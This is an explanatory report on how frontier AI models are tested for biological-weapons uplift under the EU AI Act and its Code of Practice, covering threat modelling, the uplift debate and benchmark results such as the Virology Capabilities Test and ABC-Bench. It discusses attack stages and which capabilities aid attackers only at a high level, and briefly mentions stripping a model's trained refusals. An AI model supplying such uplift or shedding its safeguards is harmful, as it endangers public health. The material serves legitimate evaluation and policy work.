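# Biological threat evaluations of frontier AI models under the EU AI Act

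## What does the EU AI Act require of frontier models, and where do biological tests come in?

A biological threat evaluation tests whether an AI model has capabilities that could help someone cause biological harm. For example, a tester might give a chatbot the notes from a classroom experiment in which baker's yeast failed to grow, ask which step went wrong, and compare the reply with the answers of working biologists. Baker's yeast is harmless, but finding the fault in laboratory work from a written description is a general skill that a person with bad intentions and little training would also need. Testers call a harmless substitute like this a proxy task. Other evaluations test for knowledge that few people have, or check whether volunteers get further with a model's help than without it.

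These tests now have a legal function in the European Union under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act's rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as recruitment software or the software in a medical device. A separate chapter covers the large models on which companies build such products. It requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and limit their risks. Biology comes in through two definitions and a recital, rather than through the obligation itself.

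### From the definitions to the duty to test

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. The European Commission's rule of thumb, given in its questions and answers on the Act, is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU, for payment or free. The Commission also counts some purely internal use as placing on the market, for instance when a company needs the model to serve customers in the EU.

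"Frontier model" is an industry term for the most capable of these models. The nearest legal term is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which rests on two definitions in Article 3, both reproduced in the annotated edition of the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it can do at least as much as the most advanced models of this kind have been shown to do. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that arises specifically from such capabilities, can spread widely through the chain of companies and products that use the models, and significantly affects the Union market. That effect may come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large.

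The Act defines "high-impact" capabilities relative to the best models, so the threshold rises as those models improve, but the amount of help a would-be attacker needs does not change.

Biological risks fall within the definition of systemic risk because it covers public health and public security, and the Act's preamble makes the connection explicit. *Recital 110* lists possible systemic risks ranging from biased outputs to models that copy themselves. The list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, where the concern is "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", including for the development or use of weapons. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but impose no duties of their own. Experts with a well-equipped laboratory could do harm long before chatbots existed, so this recital suggests that testers examine how many more people could do so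 with a model's help. Researchers use the term uplift for how much better people do with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

Under the same recital, systemic risk depends on a model's access to tools, how its provider releases it and how easily users can remove its guardrails, as well as on its capabilities. A provider that examines only the model's textbook knowledge of biology therefore leaves out part of what the legislators had in mind. *Scope and objectives*, a European Commission overview of the Act, gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks as its first example of what a powerful model could enable.

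Article 55(1) sets out what the provider of a model with systemic risk must do:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, together with their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
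- (c) track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models) and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay;
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure on which it runs.

A biological threat evaluation is one way of carrying out duty (a), and its results are evidence for duty (b). The article contains no list of tests and no pass mark. For biology, (b) probably matters more than (a), because a provider could satisfy the letter of (a) with tests that have no bearing on a foreseeable risk to public health, but it could not then claim to have assessed that risk. Since (b) also covers development and use, a single round of testing just before launch is hardly enough. Duty (d) also matters for biology, because a thief who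 copies a model's parameters can run it outside the provider's monitoring and remove the refusals the provider trained into it.

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk.

### The compute presumption

The legislators wanted providers to know early whether the duties would apply, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so they used computing power as a stand-in. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic) in total. This is a hundred times the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose.

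Providers reserve computing power long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before a large pre-training run, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of general data. The total includes computation used to generate artificial training data, unless those data are publicly accessible. A provider that crosses the threshold, or learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks.

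The count does not measure knowledge of biology. A provider must assess biological risk because its model is large, and nobody has to show first that the model has dangerous knowledge. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it misses small models with unusual biological skills unless the Commission designates them. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission may designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

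A provider may contest the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply in full until the European Commission accepts that argument. In the Commission's view, training a model to refuse dangerous requests mitigates a systemic risk but does not remove it. To leave the category, the provider would have to show that the model poses no systemic risk even without its safeguards.

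A company that modifies somebody else's model can itself become a provider. The Commission's indicative threshold is more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Few modifications currently reach this level.

### The timetable and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 55 has applied to providers since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or have one recalled began on that date. The Commission had announced that it would spend the year in between on technical exchanges with providers.

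Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This transition period can also cover later releases, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, even if the provider sells it under several names. For example, a company might release a model in May 2025 and a heavily retrained version in October 2026, with a new name and much better results in biology. If both versions come from the same pre-training run, the company may have no obligations under Article 55 for the new one until August 2027. The Commission chose this rule for legal certainty, since nobody has yet found a good way to distinguish a minor update from a new model. It concedes that outsiders may need non-public details of the training to tell which releases the law treats as new.

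In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, which was six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Omnibus's best-known change delays the rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. These rules cover products in sensitive fields such as employment and law enforcement. The rules on systemic risk are in a different part of the Act, so the delay gives providers of frontier models no extra time. The Omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, along with the start date of August 2025 and the transition period for older models.

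The amendments generally give the AI Office sole supervision of an AI system when its provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities still handle some cases, particularly those with specific sectoral supervision. The legislators also asked the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The amendment most relevant to biological testing concerns the legal weight of codes of practice.

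### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies a method for testing for biological risk, which Article 55(1) does not. The Commission appointed independent experts with backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking to chair the drafting, which took nine months. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants. Two of the Code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk, and "the Code" below refers to that chapter.

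Signing the Code is voluntary because the obligation comes from the Act. The Code is one way for providers to show that they comply, and the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate. Signing makes showing compliance somewhat easier, because the Commission focuses on whether the company follows the Code and does not ask it to justify its whole approach from first principles.

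Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, however. Under *Article 55(2)*, only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, gives a provider the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the duties it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The European Parliament and Council stated in recital 41 of the Omnibus that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding form of decision, and now require it to assess each code and publish the result. A signatory that has carried out every measure on biological risk therefore has good evidence in its favour, but the Commission could in principle still conclude that the signatory's testing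 fell short of Article 55.

Companies that do not sign the Code must show compliance by "other adequate means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code. They have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why those measures are sufficient, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life. A company that refuses to sign may therefore still be measured against the Code, though it can argue that a different method works as well.

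*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's official page on the Code, listed 21 signatories to the whole Code in September 2026. They include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The others are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, bringing that chapter's total to 22. The total is a poor guide to how many companies test for biological risk, because the Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers and lets companies sign even if they have no model with systemic risk and no plans for one.

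The Commission keeps no list of companies that refused to sign the code. Meta had announced that it would not sign, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and it was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were also missing, though absence is weaker evidence than a public refusal. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the list is shorter than the 26 names that Euronews counted at the start.

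The AI Office will review the text at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. The Commission would consider a rapid update if there were an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm, but the update would need the signatories' agreement.

The Code sets a fixed order for a signatory's work. The provider first identifies the systemic risks that its model could pose, and must always consider CBRN risks. It then analyses each risk. Biological threat evaluations are part of this step, along with other evidence about the model and its likely users. The provider then decides whether the risks are acceptable. It mitigates them with safeguards and security measures, returning to the analysis if they remain too high, and reports the outcome to the AI Office in a Model Report.

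## Which routes from a model to biological harm do the tests try to cover?

Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must analyse. The first is CBRN risk, defined as the risk of enabling CBRN attacks or accidents. A model could do this by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or by significantly increasing the impact they achieve. Both routes cover everything from the design and acquisition of a weapon or dangerous material to its release and use. Under the Code's glossary, such lists are minimums, so a provider that finds a third route must consider it as well.

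Most published uplift studies assume a user who wants to cause harm. The definition also covers a well-meaning researcher who has an accident after following a model's bad advice, but that case gets much less attention.

The Code gives no figure for "significantly", and researchers interpret it differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers only scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, and measures uplift against search engines, open literature and online forums. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues would start with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, because harm from an agent that does not spread between people is self-limiting. They are writing about models trained on biological data, but the same choice arises for chatbots. An attack aimed at causing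 several hundred casualties with a non-contagious agent would be within the framework's scope but a low priority for Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues.

### Novices and experts

Evaluators usually separate two cases, which roughly match the Code's two routes. In the first, a model helps a novice towards a threat that specialists already know how to produce. In the second, it helps a skilled group towards something worse than the group could have made alone. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting on a meeting of experts, calls the first diffusion and the second amplification. Some participants worried most about language models, which give more people access to knowledge and problem-solving. Others were more concerned about specialised biological design tools, which may extend what sophisticated actors can do.

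Measuring how much a model helps novices and how much it helps experts requires different tests. To find out whether the model can give novices the knowledge of any trained biologist, testers can compare beginners who have the model with beginners who have only the internet. Experts gain nothing from textbook answers, so testers have to find out whether the model contributes something a specialist lacks. This is harder to score because few people are qualified to judge the answers.

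Diffusion matters because few people have the necessary skills and access to materials. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of only about 30,000 worldwide. Even modest help could enlarge that group considerably if it reached enough people who fall just short.

Many of those people are neither novices nor experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Specialists in neighbouring fields may use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. A provider that tests only complete beginners and leading experts could therefore miss the group that benefits most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review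 by international experts, researchers still disagree about whether dangerous capabilities mainly enable novices or make skilled actors more efficient.

### From a scenario to an estimate

Measure 2.2 of the Code requires the provider to write risk scenarios for each systemic risk, describing how the risk from the model could lead to harm. The provider decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both are appropriate. For example, a scenario might describe a person with an unrelated degree, a small budget and six months to spare who tries to reproduce a known threat with a chatbot's help.

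Under Measure 3.3, the provider turns the scenarios into a risk model, which sets out the pathways from the AI model to the harm. Most of the industry calls this threat modelling. In the example, the provider would divide the attempt into broad stages such as planning, acquisition, production and release, then ask where this person would probably fail and whether advice from a chatbot could change that. If the person is most likely to fail because laboratory work goes wrong for no obvious reason, the provider needs a test of troubleshooting, and the failed yeast experiment is a proxy task for this. A high score on that task is only weak evidence about the scenario if the main obstacle is getting hold of materials.

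The Code lists model evaluations before risk modelling, but it lets the steps overlap and repeat, so a provider can revisit its scenarios after a surprising test result. The scenarios also affect elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to show its full capability. Under Appendix 3.2, the testers' elicitation must at least match what the misuse actors in the scenario could manage. A scenario about a group with good programmers therefore requires more effort than one about a person typing questions into an app.

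Providers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes fixing six attributes of the imagined attacker before testing starts: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He compares this to a medical trial, where researchers write down their analysis plan before they see the data. Without such a profile, a provider with an awkward result can decide afterwards that the volunteers were more skilled than a realistic attacker, and nobody can show otherwise.

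Pannu and colleagues would test for general capabilities rather than build evaluations around particular scenarios or lists of pathogens. They point to decades of oversight of risky biological research, in which lists gave a false sense of security and became outdated as technology changed. They also cite a US National Academies panel's conclusion that it is futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. The Code requires scenarios, but a provider can meet much of this objection by writing them in terms of skills and stages rather than named biological agents. The scenario then explains why a capability matters, and the test result remains useful if a real attacker chooses another route.

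In the last step, Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets it choose the format. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, rates Beam's biological weapons risk as "Limited" under the developer's own framework, on the grounds that the model adds an immaterial amount to what open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) already offer. This rating covers only the risk that one model adds, so it does not tell a reader how likely an attack is. If every developer reasons this way, the baseline can rise with each release even though each increase looks immaterial.

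### A worked example with four stages

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has four stages and that someone without a model would have success chances of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. An attempt succeeds only if all four stages do, so the chance per attempt is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200. If a model doubles the chance at the second stage, the overall chance also doubles, to 0.01, or one in 100.

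| Effect of the model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Doubles stage 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Makes stage 1 certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Makes stage 2 certain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Doubles every stage | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.08 |

Perfect help with the first stage only doubles the total chance of success, because that stage was already fairly easy. Perfect help with the second raises the total tenfold, but only to 0.05, because the other three stages still limit it. The second row assumes that the model doesn't affect those other stages, which is doubtful for a general-purpose model that can answer questions about all of them. In the last row, the model only doubles the chance of success at each stage, and the total rises sixteenfold. A provider that tests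 one stage thoroughly and assumes no effect on the rest could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

Multiplying the figures also assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that people who get through one stage are no more or less likely than others to get through the next. In reality, the same skills help at several stages. Suppose that one would-be attacker in ten is a trained biologist who always gets through stages 2 and 3. The other nine always fail at stage 2, but each would have a one-in-nine chance at stage 3 if someone else did stage 2 for them. The average chance of success is still 0.1 at stage 2 and 0.2 at stage 3, but one person in ten now gets through both stages, rather than one in fifty. This raises the chance of a successful attempt to 0.025, five times the original figure.

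If a model doubles the average for stage 2 by getting one of the nine untrained people through it, that person still has only a one-in-nine chance at stage 3. The total therefore rises from 0.025 to about 0.028, whereas it would double under the simple calculation. In this example, the independence assumption makes the starting risk look too small and the model's effect look too large. To avoid the error, the provider has to estimate the chance of success at each stage among the people who reach it, and separate tests of separate skills do not measure that.

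The result is also the chance of success per attempt. If a model doubles that chance and also persuades five times as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks rises tenfold. The Code accordingly lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among its sources of systemic risk. The 0.005 also doesn't measure severity, so it may stay the same even if a model helps experts cause ten times as much harm.

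### Is information the bottleneck?

The most important disagreement in this field is about which stages a model can affect. A chatbot could remove the main obstacle if would-be attackers fail mainly because they lack information, but it would help them much less if they fail at the laboratory work or cannot get materials.

Peppin and colleagues argue that information is usually only an early part of the chain leading to biological harm. An attacker must still make the agent and disperse it, which they say takes specialist training, equipment, materials and a well-resourced laboratory. They also found the evidence for uplift thin. Of the four early studies of language models they reviewed, one had no comparison group with internet access alone, and none of the other three reported a statistically significant effect. They knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information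 with success at the later stages. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and recommended analysing the whole chain instead of a model's knowledge of biology alone.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the opposing case in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND. Many safety assessments rely on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words, as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey argue that much of this know-how can be put into words, and that a model can then supply it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of their argument, describes how they break the supposed barrier down into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could give guidance on each.

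They have two kinds of evidence. The first is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who taught himself complex chemistry, largely from online sources, and built a bomb. The second is a set of dialogues with three models from 2024, which they judged to have given accurate guidance on a technically demanding biological task. The extremist's case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes do without formal training, but it involved chemistry rather than biology, and we can't tell from one success how many others failed. The dialogues are evidence about the quality of the instructions, not about whether an untrained reader would carry them out correctly.

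Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, answers this argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that it holds only if tacit knowledge is defined narrowly. Some skills are unconscious, so the people who have them cannot describe them, and others belong to a team and disappear when it breaks up. Her main example is a plant in Kazakhstan that was meant to produce a Soviet weapon designed at a Russian institute. The plant had detailed protocols and samples, but it needed five years and a visit from the original scientists before it could produce the weapon. The case shows that good instructions can be insufficient even for professionals. The delay is a poor guide to how long a small group would need, though, because a state programme probably attempts a harder task.

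Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that novices cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that each stage of development has its own requirements, so success at one may not carry over to the next. The untrained person in the worked example is in this situation, since they get through stage 2 with help and then usually fail. Her point about errors weakens as models make fewer of them, but her point about stages does not depend on the quality of the advice.

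The early null results may be out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and that better models soon appeared. It also says that current models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, including real-time troubleshooting by video and audio. The Belfer Center at Harvard likewise considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, because models can substitute for know-how that used to take decades to acquire. But advice from a model does not provide equipment or regulated materials, and some experts cited in the international report still see these as serious obstacles for novices.

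The 2026 evidence has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. According to the international report, recent controlled studies and benchmarks suggest that models provide substantially more help than the internet alone, though larger studies need to confirm this. It is now hard to maintain that models merely repeat what a search engine would find. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the results for laboratory work as mixed, and it is still unclear whether models' advice gets an unskilled person through the practical stages.

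The type of test affects which kinds of help it can detect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) criticises tests that put a single question to a model, because they probably miss the help a person gets over a long exchange. It instead studies novices working with models on computer-based tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes uplift in knowledge from "real uplift", which shows only when people do hands-on work, and finds few public attempts to measure real uplift. A provider that regards practical skill as the main barrier needs evidence of real uplift before it can quantify the middle stages of its risk model.

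In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where missing or poor scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Providers therefore do not have to wait for researchers to agree, and a provider that assumes its model makes no difference to laboratory work needs a better reason than the absence of a conclusive trial.

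## What do the written and computer-based tests measure, and how do models score?

In many biological threat evaluations, the tester gives the model a set of questions or computer tasks and compares its score with a human baseline, which is the score of people, usually experts, on the same test. These evaluations need no laboratory or volunteers, and a provider can repeat them for every new version of a model. It is hard to tell what a score means for a risk scenario, because planning an attack is different from taking a test.

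Some tests come closer to that person's situation than others. The simplest are multiple-choice questions about facts. Others present a faulty procedure or a failed experiment, and the most realistic give the model software tools and a task to complete. More realistic tests are harder to score, and a fair human comparison is harder to find.

### Multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge

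*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, an open test of hazardous knowledge. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. This one has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, including 1,520 on biology (WMDP-Bio). The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, built it with academics and consultants from about twenty other institutions, at a cost of more than $200,000.

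The writers started from a risk model much like the one the Code requires. They divided the development of a biological weapon into stages, from the first idea to testing and release, and wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know along the way, mainly for agents that could cause a pandemic. They could not publish the most dangerous knowledge, so they asked about closely related facts or facts that someone would have to learn first. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and two more specialists judged whether each biology question was too sensitive to release.

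The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then tested two open-weight models on them. The models did about as well on these as on the published questions. A model's score on the public set is therefore probably a fair guide to how much of the more sensitive knowledge it has, although the evidence for this comes from only two fairly small models.

OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 81.6% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, GPT-4 answered about 75% of the questions correctly without guessing. The true share may be lower, because a model that can rule out two options has an even chance of picking the right one. Li and colleagues compare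 the models with chance and with one another, but not with people, so their results don't show whether GPT-4 would outscore a typical biologist.

The test was designed to support a conclusion only when a model scores low, because such a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. A model that scores high isn't necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a sequence of steps. Few of today's frontier models are likely to score low enough to be reassuring, given that even Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model of the time, scored 65.5%.

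Li and colleagues also considered the objection that equipment and materials, rather than knowledge, are the real obstacle. They replied that automation and outsourcing may weaken that obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it.

### Finding the error in a laboratory protocol

A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment, including quantities, temperatures and times. Someone who knows many facts about biology may still be unable to tell why a protocol failed, and for the person with an unrelated degree and six months to spare, this could end the attempt.

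FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, tested this skill in LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that covers biologists' everyday work, such as reading papers and figures, searching databases, handling DNA sequences and planning experiments. In its ProtocolQA part, the model receives a protocol with a planted error and picks the answer from several options. FutureHouse wanted to know whether models could be useful research assistants, but safety testers also use the questions as proxy tasks.

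Whether models outperform people on LAB-Bench depends on the model. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's safety report on a coding model, compares that model with similarly capable open-source ones. All of them scored below the human experts on every part except a set of questions about scientific papers, where they needed a search tool to do well. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) cites several results from stronger models that approach the maximum score on parts of LAB-Bench or exceed the human baseline. The lower scores would therefore reassure a provider only if its own model were no more capable than those in the first comparison.

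LABBench2, the successor, has 1,912 tasks, including 125 in the new protocol part. Specialists took published protocols, and some unpublished ones of their own, and introduced an error such as a changed incubation temperature. The error had to unambiguously spoil the experiment. The model reads a description of the bad result and must name the one mistake that explains it, without answer options. The limit of one matters because models tend to suggest several changes at once, and a long enough list would usually contain the right one.

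Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the original LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. The models were no longer given answer options or, in many tasks, the right document. Part of their high scores on the original test therefore came from its format.

Web search and code execution substantially raised many LABBench2 scores, though models still did badly at finding exact records in specialised databases. A provider that tests a model without these tools may underestimate what users who have them will get from it.

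Laurent and colleagues compare the models' scores with scores on the older benchmark rather than with human scores. A provider using ProtocolQA's successor therefore has a more realistic test but no published expert score for comparison.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the test most likely to matter to the European Commission. It was developed by SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it, as part of a consortium, to develop biological threat evaluations for the AI Act. Over three years, SecureBio will integrate established tests, including the VCT, into the Commission's assessment framework. It will also write new tests to fill gaps and collect human baselines.

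SecureBio built the VCT with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the two organisations wanted something other than an exam because questions about academic facts miss troubleshooting, a large part of successful laboratory work. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop the 322 questions.

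Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. *Biological weapons development*, a page on TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, says the knowledge tested had to be important for competent laboratory work and hard to find by searching the web, and other experts had to confirm the answers. The questions cover methods that could serve both useful and harmful research but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The VCT is a proxy task, like the yeast question, but a much closer one because it concerns work with viruses.

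The VCT is also much harder to guess correctly than WMDP-Bio. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, any number of the statements under a question may be correct, and the model gets credit only if it selects exactly the right ones. Five statements allow 32 possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option question with one right answer.

The all-or-nothing rule also widens the differences between test-takers' scores. If each question has five statements and mistakes on them are independent, a test-taker who judges 85% of the statements correctly gets 0.85⁵, or about 44%, of the questions right.

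| Single statements judged correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 3% |
| 74% | 22% |
| 85% | 44% |
| 95% | 77% |

When the test came out in 2025, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. Under the simplified assumptions, the experts judged about 74% of the statements correctly and o3 about 85%. The model clearly did better, but its score was about twice the experts' partly because of the scoring rule.

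Even good virologists could average as low as the experts did. The questions were chosen because an internet search would not settle them, and a virologist who got four statements right and one wrong received no credit for the question.

SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist using only questions from that person's speciality, and o3 outscored 94% of them. This is better evidence than the two averages because it rules out the possibility that the experts had harder questions. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) puts OpenAI's older GPT-4o level with the median virologist.

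Scores have continued to rise since then. TakeOverBench lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, although the test settings may have differed from those used for o3. In a later round of tests that included GPT-5.4, an unreleased model scored higher on the VCT than any other model SecureBio had tested.

Providers do not always run the whole test. *Beam Model Technical Report* places Beam among the highest-performing models on the VCT, but its developer used only the 107 questions without images. The report lists 279 questions in the full benchmark, fewer than the 322 in earlier descriptions, so Beam's result leaves out more than 60% of the test. It can't be compared directly with the results of models tested on all the questions.

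Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. SecureBio has one test on work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons, and another on molecular biology. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in these tests. SecureBio corrects for refusals by scoring a model only on the questions it attempted. This avoids treating refusals as a lack of knowledge, but it can leave very few answers to score. If a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets six of the other ten right, its corrected score is 60%, with a margin of about 15 percentage points either way from chance alone. Those ten questions are also probably unrepresentative, since the model is most likely to refuse the ones that look most dangerous. Testing a helpful-only model, a version without its trained refusals, avoids the problem, but outside testers can do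 this only if the provider gives them access to one.

### Long answers and expert graders

The most natural way to test a model is to grade what it writes, because a user who asks a chatbot why an experiment failed gets several paragraphs in reply. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on scientists' real requests to AI agents, describes a wider move toward grading written answers. In LifeSciBench, for example, models write free-form answers to expert-level life science questions, and graders mark them against a rubric.

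A rubric lists the points that a good answer should contain and the marks for each. For the failed yeast experiment, it might give two marks for naming the faulty step, two for explaining how it stopped the yeast from growing, and one for suggesting a way to check. A model that only guessed the right step would then get two marks out of five, so the grader can tell it from one that understands the problem.

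Unless a rubric deducts marks for serious errors, its scores can exaggerate how much an answer would help a novice. An answer might earn four marks out of five and still include one piece of bad advice that ruins the experiment. An expert would ignore the mistake, but a novice might follow it, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warned.

Grading is also expensive because specialists have to read every answer, and they may disagree. A second model can grade faster but may share the tested model's misconceptions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing both with a program where possible. A program can check whether a DNA sequence meets a specification, but it can't grade advice about a failed experiment.

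Testers can also ask specialists for their overall judgement without using a rubric. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, staff with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics held technical conversations with OpenAI's model and gave it tasks. They found its answers concise and conceptually refined, and concluded that it gave experts meaningful uplift on work with both useful and harmful applications, although it still needed human input. This method can pick up things that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. But it produces no score to compare with a human baseline, and other specialists might have reached a different conclusion.

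### Agents that use biology software

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it work through many steps, for instance by writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, built the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) to measure agents' biological capabilities. Large AI companies use it to test their models.

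ABC-Bench has three tasks. In the first, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier could make and that join into a longer sequence. In the second, it writes a program for a laboratory robot that moves liquids between containers. Both tasks are routine in molecular biology. The third concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on the orders they receive. The tasks represent three steps on a possible path to a hazardous DNA sequence, but not the whole path. A program scores the first two tasks, giving partial credit for each requirement the agent meets.

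For the human baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task, received $200 for each one they finished, and were not allowed to use AI. Altogether they spent 175 hours on the benchmark. The agents attempted each task ten times.

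| | DNA design | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts (mean) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 |
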